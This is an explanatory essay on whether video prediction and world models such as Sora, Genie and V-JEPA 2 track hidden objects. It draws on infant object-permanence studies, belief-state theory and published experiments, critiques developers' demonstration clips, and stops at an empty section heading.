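# Do video prediction models keep track of objects they cannot see?

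## What video prediction models are and what it means to keep track of a hidden object

A video prediction model is a neural network trained to fill in or continue video. The training software removes or corrupts part of a clip, has the network estimate the missing part, and adjusts the network to reduce the error. Nobody has to label the objects in the footage or their locations. Some of these models, called video generators, produce watchable video. OpenAI's Sora, Google's Veo and the open model Wan, for example, turn a written description into a clip. Others, such as Meta's V-JEPA 2, do not produce images.

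Objects in ordinary footage often go out of sight, as when a pedestrian walks behind a bus or a hand closes over a coin. Researchers use the term occlusion when something in front of an object or around it hides it from view. A person, animal or machine has object permanence if it treats the hidden object as still existing in a definite place. It is hard to say whether video prediction models have object permanence, because the term covers several abilities and a model can have some of them without the others. The models also work so differently that they can make the same correct prediction for quite different reasons.

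### How the models work

Most video generators today use diffusion, which turns random noise into video in small steps. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), the technical report on Sora, describes how Sora does this. One network compresses raw video, in both time and space, into a much smaller array of numbers. The software cuts this array into patches, each covering a small area of the picture over a short time. It then adds noise to the patches, and a second network learns to recover the clean ones. This network is a transformer, the design behind language models, in which each element of the input can use information from other elements. To make a new video, the system starts with a grid of pure noise, removes the noise over many steps, and uses a decoder to turn the result into pixels.

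The technical report *Wan* (2025) supplies figures. Wan's compression network shrinks a clip by a factor of four in time and eight in each direction of the picture. A five-second clip of 81 frames, at 1280 by 720 pixels, comes down to 21 time slots of 3,600 patches each, or about 75,600 patches. For each training example the software picks a mixing level *t* between 0 and 1 and forms

*x*ₜ = *t* · *x*₁ + (1 − *t*) · *x*₀

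where *x*₁ is the compressed video and *x*₀ is noise. The network receives the mixture, the value of *t* and a text description, and has to estimate *x*₁ − *x*₀, the direction that leads from the noise to the video. Generation starts at *t* = 0 and follows the estimated direction, a little at a time, to *t* = 1.

Wan's transformer generates all the frames of a clip together, and every patch can draw on every other, including later ones. When an object disappears and returns, the model may therefore have matched the frames before and after without keeping track of the object while it was hidden. This is only a possibility, but it is a reason for caution about any single clip in which something vanishes and comes back.

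Autoregressive models predict video piece by piece, in order. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (NVIDIA, 2025) presents models of this type alongside a family of diffusion models. A separate compression network, the tokenizer, converts each small block of video (up to eight frames deep and 16 pixels square) into a token, which is one of 64,000 whole numbers. A transformer then assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the tokens so far. The training loss is the sum of −log *P*, where *P* is the probability the transformer gave to each token that actually came next, so confident wrong predictions add the most to the loss. At the resolution NVIDIA used, a clip of 34 frames comes to 12,800 tokens. To generate video, the model adds its own output to the sequence and continues from there.

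The context window is the stretch of earlier video that a model can use when it makes the next part. NVIDIA trained the autoregressive models first with a window of 17 frames and then with one of 34. Diffusion models have a similar limit when they are used to make longer videos. NVIDIA made long videos by chaining segments, starting each new segment from the last nine frames of the one before. If those nine frames all show a closed hand, the next segment receives no picture of the coin inside it. Any coin that appears when the hand opens must then come from the text prompt, from some trace in the look of the hand, or from what hands in the training footage usually hold. While the coin's last appearance is still inside the window, the model can copy it from there. In both cases, the coin can reappear without the model keeping a lasting record of the scene.

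V-JEPA 2 belongs to a third type, the latent predictor, which predicts abstract features of the hidden parts of a video and leaves the pixels alone. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, cut each clip into blocks two frames deep and 16 pixels square and drop some of them, a step known as masking. An encoder network turns the remaining blocks into lists of numbers, the features. A predictor network receives these features, together with placeholders that mark where the missing blocks were, and puts out features for the missing blocks. The targets come from a second copy of the encoder, which processes the unmasked clip. In symbols, training minimises

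‖*P*(Δ, *E*(*x*)) − *Ē*(*y*)‖₁

on the masked blocks, where *x* is the masked clip, *y* the full one, Δ the placeholders, *E* the encoder, *P* the predictor and *Ē* the second copy. The weights of *Ē* are a slow running average of the weights of *E*, and the training step does not adjust them directly. Without that precaution the encoder could drive the error to zero by giving every block the same features.

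The argument for predicting features instead of pixels is that much of a picture is unpredictable and unimportant. A model that generates pixels has to predict the position of every blade of grass in a field, while features can leave out the grass and include the path of a moving object. Assran and colleagues trained their model on more than a million hours of video, using clips of 16 frames at first and up to 64 later.

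Masking removes part of the picture, whereas an occluded object is hidden behind something the picture still shows, such as a hand covering a coin. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, also point out that V-JEPA's masks span the whole clip. The network therefore gets no earlier view of the region it has to fill in, and so gets little training on regions that have just become hidden.

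One system can combine these ways of building a model. *Cosmos 3* (2026), for instance, uses both autoregressive reasoning and diffusion-based generation in a single architecture.

An interactive video model generates frames in response to a user's movements or camera commands. NVIDIA describes the general form as a function that takes all observations so far and a current intervention, and returns the next observation. If the intervention is a key press, the next frames have to wait for the user. The model can no longer generate an object's disappearance and return together, because the user has not yet decided when to turn the camera back and can leave the object out of view for the rest of the session. Sessions in Google's Project Genie lasted at most 60 seconds, according to a 2026 feature in Mint. The feature also claims that when Genie generates one aisle of a shop, the neighbouring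 aisles do not exist for the model until the user walks into them. That may well be right, but the claim needs experimental evidence and the article cites none.

### Two meanings of "world model"

Google presents Project Genie as a "world model", and NVIDIA calls its Cosmos systems "world foundation models". Used this way, the term refers to a software product that generates scenes, often ones a user can move through. The start-up World Labs also sells a world model in this sense, but its system, Marble, builds a complete three-dimensional space at the start, while Genie generates frames as they are needed.

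In the older meaning of the term, a world model is something inside a mind or a machine. Mint traces this meaning to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that organisms carry a "small-scale model" of the world in their heads and try out actions on it before they act. Jürgen Schmidhuber brought the term into machine learning in 1990, and he and David Ha revived it in 2018 with agents that learned video games partly by practising inside simulations that a trained network generated. For the question of hidden objects, an internal world model is a state inside the system that represents the scene and that the system uses to predict it.

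NVIDIA's definition requires past observations, an intervention and a next observation. A program could meet it by reprocessing old frames each time, without any internal state that corresponds to an object out of view. V-JEPA 2 might contain such a state even though it shows the user no scene. Evidence for the state therefore has to come from inside the model. The Mint article gives an example from language models, a network trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. In 2023, researchers found that the network's activity represented the positions of the pieces, although it had never received a picture of a board. They could also change how the network treated the game by altering that activity.

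### Object permanence and tracking

The idea of object permanence comes from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who watched what infants do when a toy disappears. He found that before about nine months, they do not lift a cloth to get a toy underneath it, even though they can lift cloths and grasp toys. He concluded that, for young infants, an object that vanishes no longer exists. He knew that from about four months, infants who lose sight of a moving object look for it further along its path, which seemed to suggest otherwise. But he thought they were continuing an action they had already begun, not acting on a belief about the hidden object. In his account, infants allow for movements of an object that they could not see only in the last of six stages.

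Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, wanted a test that did not depend on what infants do with their hands. They sat infants in front of a small stage where a wooden screen, hinged at the bottom, swung back and forth through 180 degrees like a drawbridge. They repeated the movement until the infants had largely lost interest, with the usual criterion being a fall of at least half in looking time. Then they placed a yellow box behind the screen and showed two events in turn. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped against it at 120 degrees and came back down. In the impossible event, the screen swung the full 180 degrees, passing through the space where the box stood, and revealed the box intact on its return. A one-way mirror and a second, identical stage produced the illusion.

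The infants had just watched the full swing until they were bored with it. If they ignored the hidden box, they should have looked longer at the shorter swing, which was new. Instead, the 21 infants in the main experiment looked reliably longer at the full swing, the impossible event (*p* = 0.0004). Another 22 infants saw the box placed to one side, out of the screen's way, and showed no overall preference for either swing. Baillargeon and colleagues concluded that five-month-old infants expect a hidden box to stay solid and in the same place for at least the three seconds or so between its disappearance and the moment when the screen should have hit it. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, attribute looking times in this set-up to preferences for novelty and familiarity. The method, called violation of expectation, compares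 surprise at an impossible event with surprise at a matched possible one, and researchers have since adapted it to machines.

Piaget's worry about infants who look further along the path applies at least as much to video models. A model can follow a coin sliding across a table in full view using only the last few frames, since each one shows where the coin is. Xie and Alanwar call this ability tracking and distinguish it from permanence, where the last few frames don't show the coin and the model has to rely on something else. The two are easy to confuse when an object passes behind a screen and comes out the other side. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes scenes like this among its 150 computer-animated tasks. The scenes are meant to require a persistent representation of the object, not just an extension of its last visible motion. But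 on a straight track at constant speed, both would produce the same picture. The curved tracks and repeated passes in the set make it easier to distinguish them.

### Four claims about a coin in a closed hand

"The model has object permanence" can thus mean several things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. An example shows how they differ. An unwrapped chocolate coin lies on an open palm. The hand closes over it and opens again some time later.

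1. The coin comes back looking the same. The hand opens after a second or two, and there is a coin on the palm with the same size, colour and stamp. A model can manage this by copying from the last frame that showed the coin, if that frame is still in the context window.

2. The coin's place is updated when its container moves. The fist travels from the left of the table to the right before it opens, and the coin should turn up on the right. Pasting the coin back where it was last visible now gives the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues have a harder version in which two marked boxes close over different objects, change places and reopen, so that a model has to keep the right object with the right box.

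3. Hidden change goes on. If the fist stays shut for several minutes, the chocolate should come out soft and smeared. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (2026) tests for this with processes that run while something blocks the view, the light goes off or the camera turns away. A perfect copy of the original coin, which was the right answer under the first claim, is a failure here.

4. The model holds an internal state that causes these results. While the fist is shut, some part of the network's activity stands for the coin, its place and its condition, and the network uses that activity to make the frames in which the hand opens. If researchers altered it to stand for an empty fist, the hand should open empty.

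The first three claims are about what appears on the screen, and the fourth is about why it appears. Success on the screen can have several explanations. The simplest is that the model puts a coin in every hand that opens, which works very well as long as every test hand holds a coin. Xie and Alanwar guard against this with film of real hands, comparing a coin that stays in the hand with one taken away 0.8 seconds before the hand closes and one that was never there. A model that tells the three cases apart is making some use of what happened earlier, but it might do so by going back to old frames. A network that can still access those frames could work out where the coin must be each time it needs to and hold nothing in between, which makes it hard to say whether the fourth claim applies. Hiding the coin for longer than the context window lasts would stop the model from relying on old frames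 in this way.

A model's failure to generate the right frames is also ambiguous. Baillargeon and colleagues thought that infants who don't lift the cloth probably know the toy is there but cannot yet combine two actions into a plan. A video model could likewise have the information that the coin is in the hand but not use it to generate the next frames. Xie and Alanwar report a similar gap in V-JEPA 2, where the contents of a closed box can be read from the encoder but are almost entirely missing from the predictor's output.

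## Why predicting video might require tracking hidden objects

A video prediction model might learn to keep track of hidden objects, even though nobody programs it to, because hidden objects often come back into view. If a ball rolls behind a sofa, it will probably roll out at the other end, and a model that still has information about the ball can predict the frames in which it reappears better than a model that has lost that information. Training rewards better predictions, so by this argument, enough training on enough video should produce a model that keeps track of things out of view.

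People have made much the same argument about language models. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) quote OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who said that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. They call this intuition natural but not formal. A formal version exists and is correct for a perfect predictor, but real video models are imperfect and can often predict the right frames without tracking hidden objects.

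### The belief state

*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes a video as a partial and lossy trace of the world, because different states of the world can produce the same frames. For example, an opaque screen looks the same whether or not there is a ball behind it. To predict what comes next, an observer has to consider how likely each possible state of the scene is. The belief state is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to all the possible states, making the best possible use of everything seen so far.

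Each new frame changes the belief state. If *b*(*s*) is the old probability of state *s*, and *o* is what the camera now shows, the new probability of state *s*′ is

*b*′(*s*′) ∝ *P*(*o* | *s*′) · Σₛ *P*(*s*′ | *s*) · *b*(*s*)

The sum moves the old belief forward in time by adding up the chances of arriving at *s*′ from every state the scene could have been in. The factor in front then gives more weight to states that fit the new frame. The sign ∝ means the observer divides the results by their total so that they add up to 1.

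Suppose that in 5% of scenes with a screen, a ball has gone behind it. The ball comes out the other side with probability 0.95 and otherwise gets stuck. In the remaining 95% of scenes there is no ball, and nothing comes out.

Suppose an observer arrives late, sees only the screen, and waits until a ball would have come out, but nothing does. Either a ball is there and stuck, which has probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or there was never a ball, which has probability 0.95. The observer's belief in a ball behind the screen therefore falls from 0.05 to 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.95), or about 0.0026. An observer who saw the ball go in and nothing come out should still be certain that the ball is there. If someone now lifts the screen, the two observers should expect to see different things, although the last few seconds looked the same to both.

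An optimal predictor must distinguish between two histories whenever they lead to different futures. If it makes the same prediction for both, that prediction is wrong for at least one, which raises the average loss. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) uses "belief state" more broadly, for any summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past does. Such a summary must include the ball, though it can omit much else, such as a car that has driven away for good.

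A difference between two histories may not affect the video until later. While the ball is rolling behind the screen, the next frame looks the same as it would if there were no ball. If a model carries only a summary of the past forward, and leaves out the ball because it doesn't affect the next frame, it won't have that information when the ball is due to reappear. This is why, as Shai and colleagues explain, training a model to predict only the next step can still reward it for keeping information about the distant future.

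### How much a model gains by remembering the ball

Log loss, −log *P*, measures the size of that reward. Training an autoregressive model reduces this loss, which is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

A model with memory predicts that the ball will come out with probability 0.95 if it went in and 0 otherwise. Its loss is zero in the 95% of scenes without a ball. In the other 5%, its average loss is −0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05, or about 0.199 nats, so its average over all screen scenes is about 0.010 nats. A model without memory does best by predicting the overall frequency, 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, every time. Its average loss is −0.0475 ln 0.0475 − 0.9525 ln 0.9525, or about 0.191 nats. Memory therefore reduces the average loss by about 0.18 nats per screen scene.

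But the model trains on all kinds of clips. If one clip in 1,000 has such a screen, the average gain is about 0.00018 nats per clip. NVIDIA's 34-frame clips contain 12,800 tokens, each with its own loss, so the gain would be about 0.000000014 nats per token for clips of that length. A million clips would include about 50 balls that go behind a screen.

With these numbers, remembering the hidden ball improves a model's predictions only slightly. The gain could be larger in real footage, which may contain far more occlusion than one clip in 1,000, and remembering the ball's colour, size and speed would add to it. But a model can probably improve its predictions much more by getting textures, lighting and camera movement right. Accuracy also makes a failure to remember hard to detect, since a model that never predicts that a ball will come out is right in 95.25% of scenes with a screen.

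### Other ways to get the right frames

A perfect predictor's output must depend on whether the ball went in. But the predictor need not store this fact while the ball is out of sight, because a transformer can attend to any earlier frames still in its context window.

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) studies a much simpler task, in which a network receives a list of moves along a line with a wall at each end and has to give the final position. The network's attention patterns suggest that it added up only the moves since the last contact with a wall, where the position was certain. It could give the right answer without keeping track of the position after each move.

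*Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (2020) distinguishes recalling past inputs, which transformers do very well, from maintaining a belief state that needs frequent updates. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can apply only a fixed number of changes to its internal state. It should easily find the last frame that showed a coin, but have more trouble following the coin through a long series of swaps between closed boxes.

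Giving the model an explicit internal state does not guarantee that it tracks hidden objects either. *Textual Belief States for World Models* (2026) points out that a predictor can bypass the state if it can still read the history, so accurate predictions don't show that the state contains anything useful. The same problem arises for the memory modules that some researchers add to video models.

Models that make a whole clip at once, such as Wan, can also match the frames before and after an occlusion to each other instead of tracking the hidden object. Models trained on masked video can often avoid tracking too, by filling a gap from neighbouring patches of the same instant. If the mask covers half a ball, the visible half is usually enough to predict the rest. To rule out this shortcut for V-JEPA 2, Xie and Alanwar use scenes in which only the past contains information about the hidden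 ball.

### Belief states in small transformers

The best evidence that prediction can produce belief states comes from Shai and colleagues, who used sequences of symbols rather than video. They generated the sequences with hidden Markov models, which move randomly between hidden states and emit a symbol at each move. One of these models, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. The researchers trained a transformer to predict the next symbol without giving it the hidden states.

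For every possible input, they calculated the ideal observer's belief state, which is a set of three probabilities, one for each hidden state. They plotted each belief state as a point in a triangle, and the points formed a fractal. To look for the same fractal in the network, they used linear regression to map the 64 numbers that describe its activity before the output onto the triangle. The fractal appeared there too, and it had emerged gradually during training. It still appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle.

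Another process is more relevant to hidden objects. It generates two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they differ. It has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next symbol. A network that represented only its next prediction would merge those states, which are like the screen with and without a ball behind it. But the distances between the network's representations matched the distances between belief states closely (*R*² = 0.95) and the distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (*R*² = 0.31). The researchers found this structure only when they combined the activity of all the layers.

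So a network can learn to represent two histories differently before the difference affects the next step. These worlds were tiny, though, with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, and Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses the representations to update its beliefs. Ideal updating goes step by step, while a transformer's attention processes the sequence in parallel. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) argues that the network learns a version of the update that can be computed in parallel.

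Another obstacle is that a full belief state can have more dimensions than the network has room for. Shai and colleagues note this problem for board games and ordinary language, and the same must be true of most video. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) offers a partial solution by proving that for two interacting systems of a certain kind, if their initial states are uncorrelated, a network can store its beliefs about each one separately without losing anything. If this held for ten hidden objects with ten possible places each, the network would need 100 numbers instead of ten billion. The paper also hypothesizes that such representations causally affect the network's predictions.

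### What capable agents must learn

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, start from action instead of prediction. Their agent lives in an environment with a finite number of states and receives goals, such as reaching one state and then another. The depth *n* of a goal is the number of steps it contains. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The researchers prove that anyone who can observe this agent's choices can work out the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

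√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the proof, an agent chooses between two goals. One is for an outcome to follow an action at most *k* times in a series of attempts, and the other is for it to follow more than *k* times. A capable agent picks the likelier goal, so the value of *k* at which its choice switches gives an estimate of *P*, the probability that the outcome follows the action. If *P* is 0.5 and the agent is optimal, the error is at most 0.1 with goals of depth 51 and at most 0.01 with goals of depth 5,001. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the method still recovered the environment with low average error when the agents failed completely at some goals. The method can't recover anything from agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action.

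This is a strong result, but it gives little direct support to the case for video models. A video prediction model need not pursue goals, and the theorem assumes that nothing in the environment is hidden from the agent. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops the assumption that nothing is hidden, but the goals in its proof still refer to the real states of the environment, including those the agent can't see. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to observations, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. Video training looks more like that case, since the loss depends on frames or features of frames. At most, it would push a model to learn the parts of the hidden world that affect what the camera shows later.

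### Accurate predictions from an incoherent world

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove that if a world has a finite number of states and fixed rules, a model that predicts each next step exactly right must have recovered that world's structure. They also show that a model whose predictions are only nearly right may have recovered very little of it. Their example is a version of Connect 4 with seven columns, each 1,000 places high, in which the players carry on until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random has no information about the board, yet it gives a legal move for more than 99% of board positions.

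Researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in Manhattan. The trained models' top choice for the next turn was legal almost 100% of the time, and a probe could read the current intersection from their activity in more than 90% of cases. But two routes that lead to the same intersection, with the same destination, should allow the same continuations, and the models often treated them differently. On a test of whether models treat such routes the same, where a model with a perfect map would score 1, a model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and one trained on random walks scored 0.50. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's directions, it contained impossible streets and nonexistent flyovers.

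The errors mattered when the researchers forced detours by replacing some of the shortest-route model's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest. Replacing one turn in ten reduced the share of valid routes from 99% to 6%. The random-walk model was much more robust, which suggests that varied training data helps. One weakness of these tests is that they need a cut-off for how probable a turn must be to count as accepted by the model. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes testing with adversarial sequences, which avoids such sensitive cut-offs.

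In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what a network relies on when it learns a new task. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and it predicted orbits almost perfectly (*R*² above 0.9999). Then they trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. This should have been easy for a model that had learned Newton's laws, because the force follows from the masses and positions. But the transformer's force predictions were poor, and the formulas that best described them made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to the next.

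Vafa and colleagues found that networks trained on the board game Othello tended to group together different boards that allowed the same legal next moves. When the researchers trained a network to reproduce the whole board, it often got the board wrong but the legal moves right. A video model with the same tendency would group together a screen that hides a ball and one that doesn't, since the next frame is the same in both cases.

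This result may be compatible with that of Shai and colleagues, even though their network kept such cases apart, because the experiments measured different things. Shai and colleagues read information out of a small network's activity, while Vafa and colleagues tested what their networks relied on when they learned a new task. A network can contain a distinction but make little use of it. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) also disputes how general the failure on orbits is. It argues that transformers can learn the Newtonian model if their designers build in simple preferences, such as smoothness in space and attention to recent observations, and that context length affects which model they learn.

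### A test on video

None of these experiments used video, but *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used videos of a simulated 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube. The camera shows three faces, so 12 of the 24 stickers are hidden. Each clip starts from a solved cube, and the model receives the first image and a list of nine moves. Stickers turn out of view and come back somewhere else, so copying them from earlier frames gives the wrong answer. The researchers trained diffusion models of up to a billion parameters from scratch and counted a frame as correct only if all 12 visible stickers had the right colours.

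The models learned to draw a convincing cube long before they got the stickers right. A lower loss did not reliably mean better tracking. After 1.5 million clips, a billion-parameter model had a lower loss on new clips than a 70-million-parameter model, but it got 3.67% of frames right, compared with 41% for the smaller model. With more training, the larger model reached 83.7%.

Generating the whole clip at once did not make the task easier. Among models with about 97 million parameters, one that generated the clip in order got 37.2% of frames right, while one that generated all the frames together got 0.8%. The whole-clip models never produced a clip that was correct after all nine moves. But a whole-sequence model with only 2.8 million parameters, working with lists of sticker colours instead of video, was right 99.9% of the time after 20 moves, so the difficulty evidently does not come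 from the rules of the cube.

Two further experiments suggest that the hidden stickers are a large part of the difficulty and that video prediction alone gives a weak signal about them. Showing all six faces raised accuracy substantially. Training a small model to predict the sticker colours explicitly as well as the video, and feeding the colour predictions back into it, raised its accuracy from 31.1% to 67.3% on the same number of clips.

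Even the successful models may not keep a running record of the hidden stickers. The cube always starts solved and the full list of moves stays available, so a model could work out the colours from scratch for each frame. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that to succeed on their task, a model's predictions must depend on the history, but the model doesn't need an explicit internal representation of all 24 stickers.

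## What developers' demonstrations show, from painted strokes to revisited rooms

Guo and colleagues worked with small models and a toy on which they could check every sticker. The companies that build large video generators have instead supported their claims about hidden objects with clips they chose themselves. Such a clip shows that a model can produce a result at least once, but not how often it does so, whether a simpler model would do as well, or what inside the model is responsible. The best of Google DeepMind's clips are still stronger evidence than OpenAI's clip of a painter, because they rule out explanations that the painter clip does not.

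### Sora and Sora 2

In its February 2024 report, OpenAI claimed that Sora could preserve people, animals and objects while they were hidden or out of the frame, and could show the same character in several shots of one video without changing the character's appearance. The report's examples of actions with lasting effects were a painter whose new strokes stay on the canvas and a man who leaves bite marks in a burger.

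OpenAI wrote that Sora handled connections across short and long stretches of video "often, though not always", and that it could "sometimes" simulate actions that change the world. OpenAI also reported that Sora did not model shattering glass accurately, that food did not always change correctly when someone ate it, that long videos became incoherent, and that objects appeared from nowhere. Eating is therefore among both the successes and the failures. The objects that appear from nowhere make the successes harder to interpret, because a model that tends to add dogs will sometimes add one where a hidden dog should reappear.

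The evaluation was qualitative, so "often" doesn't correspond to a measured rate. Suppose a model brings a hidden dog back correctly in only 10% of videos. If its developers make 20 videos, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Someone who sees only a correct video can't distinguish this model from one that succeeds nine times in ten. The failures likewise show that Sora could go wrong, but not how often it did.

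OpenAI also called these abilities "purely phenomena of scale", because nobody had built any notion of objects or three-dimensional space into Sora. To show the effect of scale, it compared videos from successive stages of training, using the same starting noise and input each time. The comparison was fair, and video quality improved markedly. But a model can produce better-looking videos without getting better at tracking hidden objects, as Guo and colleagues found with cubes that looked convincing but had the wrong stickers. To show that object permanence comes from scale, OpenAI would have needed to count how often hidden objects came back correctly at each stage.

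By the time OpenAI launched Sora 2, on 30 September 2025, it had dropped the qualifier "not always". In *Sora 2 is here* (2025), OpenAI describes object permanence as a simple behaviour that emerged in the first Sora as training grew. It claims that Sora 2 can follow intricate instructions over several shots "while accurately persisting world state", but admits that the model makes plenty of mistakes. One example is a missed basketball shot. In earlier models the ball might jump to the hoop because the prompt asked for a basket, whereas in Sora 2 it bounces off the backboard. Bill Peebles, the head of the Sora team, was more careful in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, saying that Sora 2 follows the laws of physics "most of the time". The ball in the basketball example would normally be in full view, so the example is about physics rather than hidden objects.

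OpenAI added that Sora 2's mistakes often look like mistakes by the person in the video. This makes sense for basketball, since real players miss shots. With hidden objects, the same explanation could be used to excuse the model's own errors. A cook who puts a spoon in one drawer and then looks in another may have made a mistake, but the model is at fault if the spoon is no longer in either drawer.

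Peebles also said that object permanence can "fall out" when every patch of a video exchanges information with every other. That explains how a hidden object could come back looking right, but the same exchange lets a model match the frames before and after an occlusion without tracking the object in between. Whole-clip models did badly on the Rubik's Cube, though they were small and the result may not apply to Sora 2. Peebles argued that models must develop an internal representation of how the world works to predict it. This is the previous section's argument, and it has the same gaps.

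OpenAI withdrew Sora on 26 April 2026, but The Decoder reports that the company kept the team together to work on world models.

### The painted stroke, step by step

For a painted stroke to look right, the brush has to touch the canvas. A mark of the right colour has to appear where the bristles touch, follow them as they move, and appear nowhere else. The mark also has to stay after the brush leaves.

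The first two steps are an achievement. A model could imitate footage of canvases slowly filling up by adding paint anywhere. If the paint appears only under the brush, the model has connected a cause with its effect. But the brush, paint and canvas are all in view at that moment, so the model doesn't need memory to make that connection.

The last step sounds more like memory, but a very simple rule is enough. Let *c*(*t*) be the colour of one spot in the picture at frame *t*. The rule is

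*c*(*t* + 1) = *c*(*t*), unless something moves across the spot or touches it

A model that follows this rule can keep a stroke on the canvas for a whole minute using only the previous frame at each step, because that frame always shows the stroke. Sora generates all its frames together, so it instead has to make neighbouring frames agree with each other, which is no harder. Bite marks in a burger can persist in the same way while the burger stays in view.

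The painter's hand probably passes over earlier strokes as it works, so such a clip may contain some real occlusion. The rule above can't restore a covered stroke when the hand moves on, because the last frame showed the hand in its place. But the occlusion would last only a moment, and few viewers would notice if a stroke came back slightly longer or further to the left.

A better test would hide the stroke on purpose. The painter makes one mark, such as a green zigzag in the lower left corner. Then someone hangs a cloth over the canvas, or the camera turns to the window and back. The mark should be arbitrary so that the model can't guess it from how paintings usually look. The text prompt shouldn't describe the mark, or the model could redraw it from the description. The researchers would also need a matching clip in which the painter lifts the brush without touching the canvas, which should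 still be blank when it comes back into view. The canvas should stay hidden for longer than the context window. Wet paint would make the test harder, because it should have run or dried in the meantime.

Interactive video models suit this test better than ordinary video generators, which make short clips and may generate the canvas's disappearance and return together.

### Looking away and back

Early interactive models did badly when players looked away. Oasis, a clone of the game Minecraft from the companies Decart and Etched, generated each frame from the previous one. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) noted that whenever a player looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground, the model lost the existing scene and generated a new world. A model that relies on the last frame should fail this way, because a frame of empty sky contains no information about the ground. Google's GameNGen,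 which generates the game Doom, lost track of enemies a few seconds after they left view, according to heise online's *Genie 3*.

Google DeepMind announced Genie 2 in December 2024. The model generates a game-like world from a single image and responds to a keyboard and mouse. It makes frames in order, using the user's actions and compressed versions of earlier frames, and its design prevents it from using later ones. Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues (2024) claimed in *Genie 2* that the model could remember parts of the world that were out of view and draw them accurately when they came back. It can't do this by matching the frames from before and after a part was out of view, but it could draw on the frames from before.

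Parker-Holder and colleagues wrote that Genie 2 kept its worlds consistent for "up to a minute", though most of their examples lasted 10 to 20 seconds. Jack Parker-Holder, who led the project, later said in the a16z speedrun interview *Inside Google DeepMind's Quest to Build Infinite Digital Worlds* that Genie 2 had shown the first signs of memory but that its worlds typically degraded after 20 seconds. The two statements are compatible, but readers of the announcement could easily have mistaken the best case for the normal one. The published clips also came from a slow version of the model, and the real-time version produced lower quality. In one outtake, a ghost appears in a garden while the player does nothing, which resembles Sora's tendency to add objects.

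Genie 3, which followed in August 2025, creates worlds from text and runs in real time at 24 frames per second. In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) illustrate its memory with the trees beside a building, which stay the same as they go in and out of view. This is better evidence of memory than a stroke that never leaves the picture. However, the model generates every frame partly from the written description, so if the description mentions trees, there will be trees whenever the user looks back. The evidence for memory is that the same trees reappear in the same places.

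Another of Google's videos comes very close to the harder test of the painted stroke. As heise online describes it, a character paints on a wall, turns around and looks back, and the paint is still in the same place. The character added the paint during the session, so a general description of the scene wouldn't be enough to restore each patch to its place. The last frame before the character looks back doesn't show the wall, so the model can't copy the paint from there. Genie 3 makes its frames one at a time, so it can't have planned the return in advance. Most of the easy explanations for Sora's painter therefore don't work for this clip.

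The painting clip leaves some other explanations open. The model may have used an earlier frame that showed the painted wall. There is also no matching clip in which the character holds the roller without painting, so the model might tend to put paint on any wall near a person who is decorating. A single video also can't show how often the paint survives. For processes that should continue out of view, *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* reports very low success rates for camera-controlled models like Genie 3.

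TechYes' *Google ai genie 3 model video game worlds real time* reports Google's claim that writing on a chalkboard also stays in place. Writing could be a better test than paint, because a viewer can spot a single wrong letter. But Parker-Holder and Fruchter acknowledge that Genie 3 often produces legible text only when the description of the world includes it. If the words on the chalkboard came from the description, the model could generate them again each time without remembering them, although it would still have to put them in the right place.

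DeepMind has disclosed little about the mechanism. Parker-Holder and Fruchter explain that when a user returns to a place after a minute, the model has to "refer back to the relevant information from a ...", and do so several times a second. That sounds more like looking up past information than keeping a running record of the scene, though the wording could fit either. They also call Genie 3's consistency emergent, and contrast it with methods such as NeRFs and Gaussian splatting, which need an explicit three-dimensional representation of a scene. So if Genie 3 has an internal world model, it learned it in training, but the lack of an explicit representation doesn't show that it has such a model.

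Stillness may help as well. Parker-Holder told a16z speedrun that Genie 3 works less well for more dynamic scenes, where the motion tends to decrease. A world is easier to keep consistent when little moves, because the correct view on returning is the old view. If the scene included a burning candle or a filling bath, the model would also have to show the change that happened out of view.

### How long Genie 3's memory lasts

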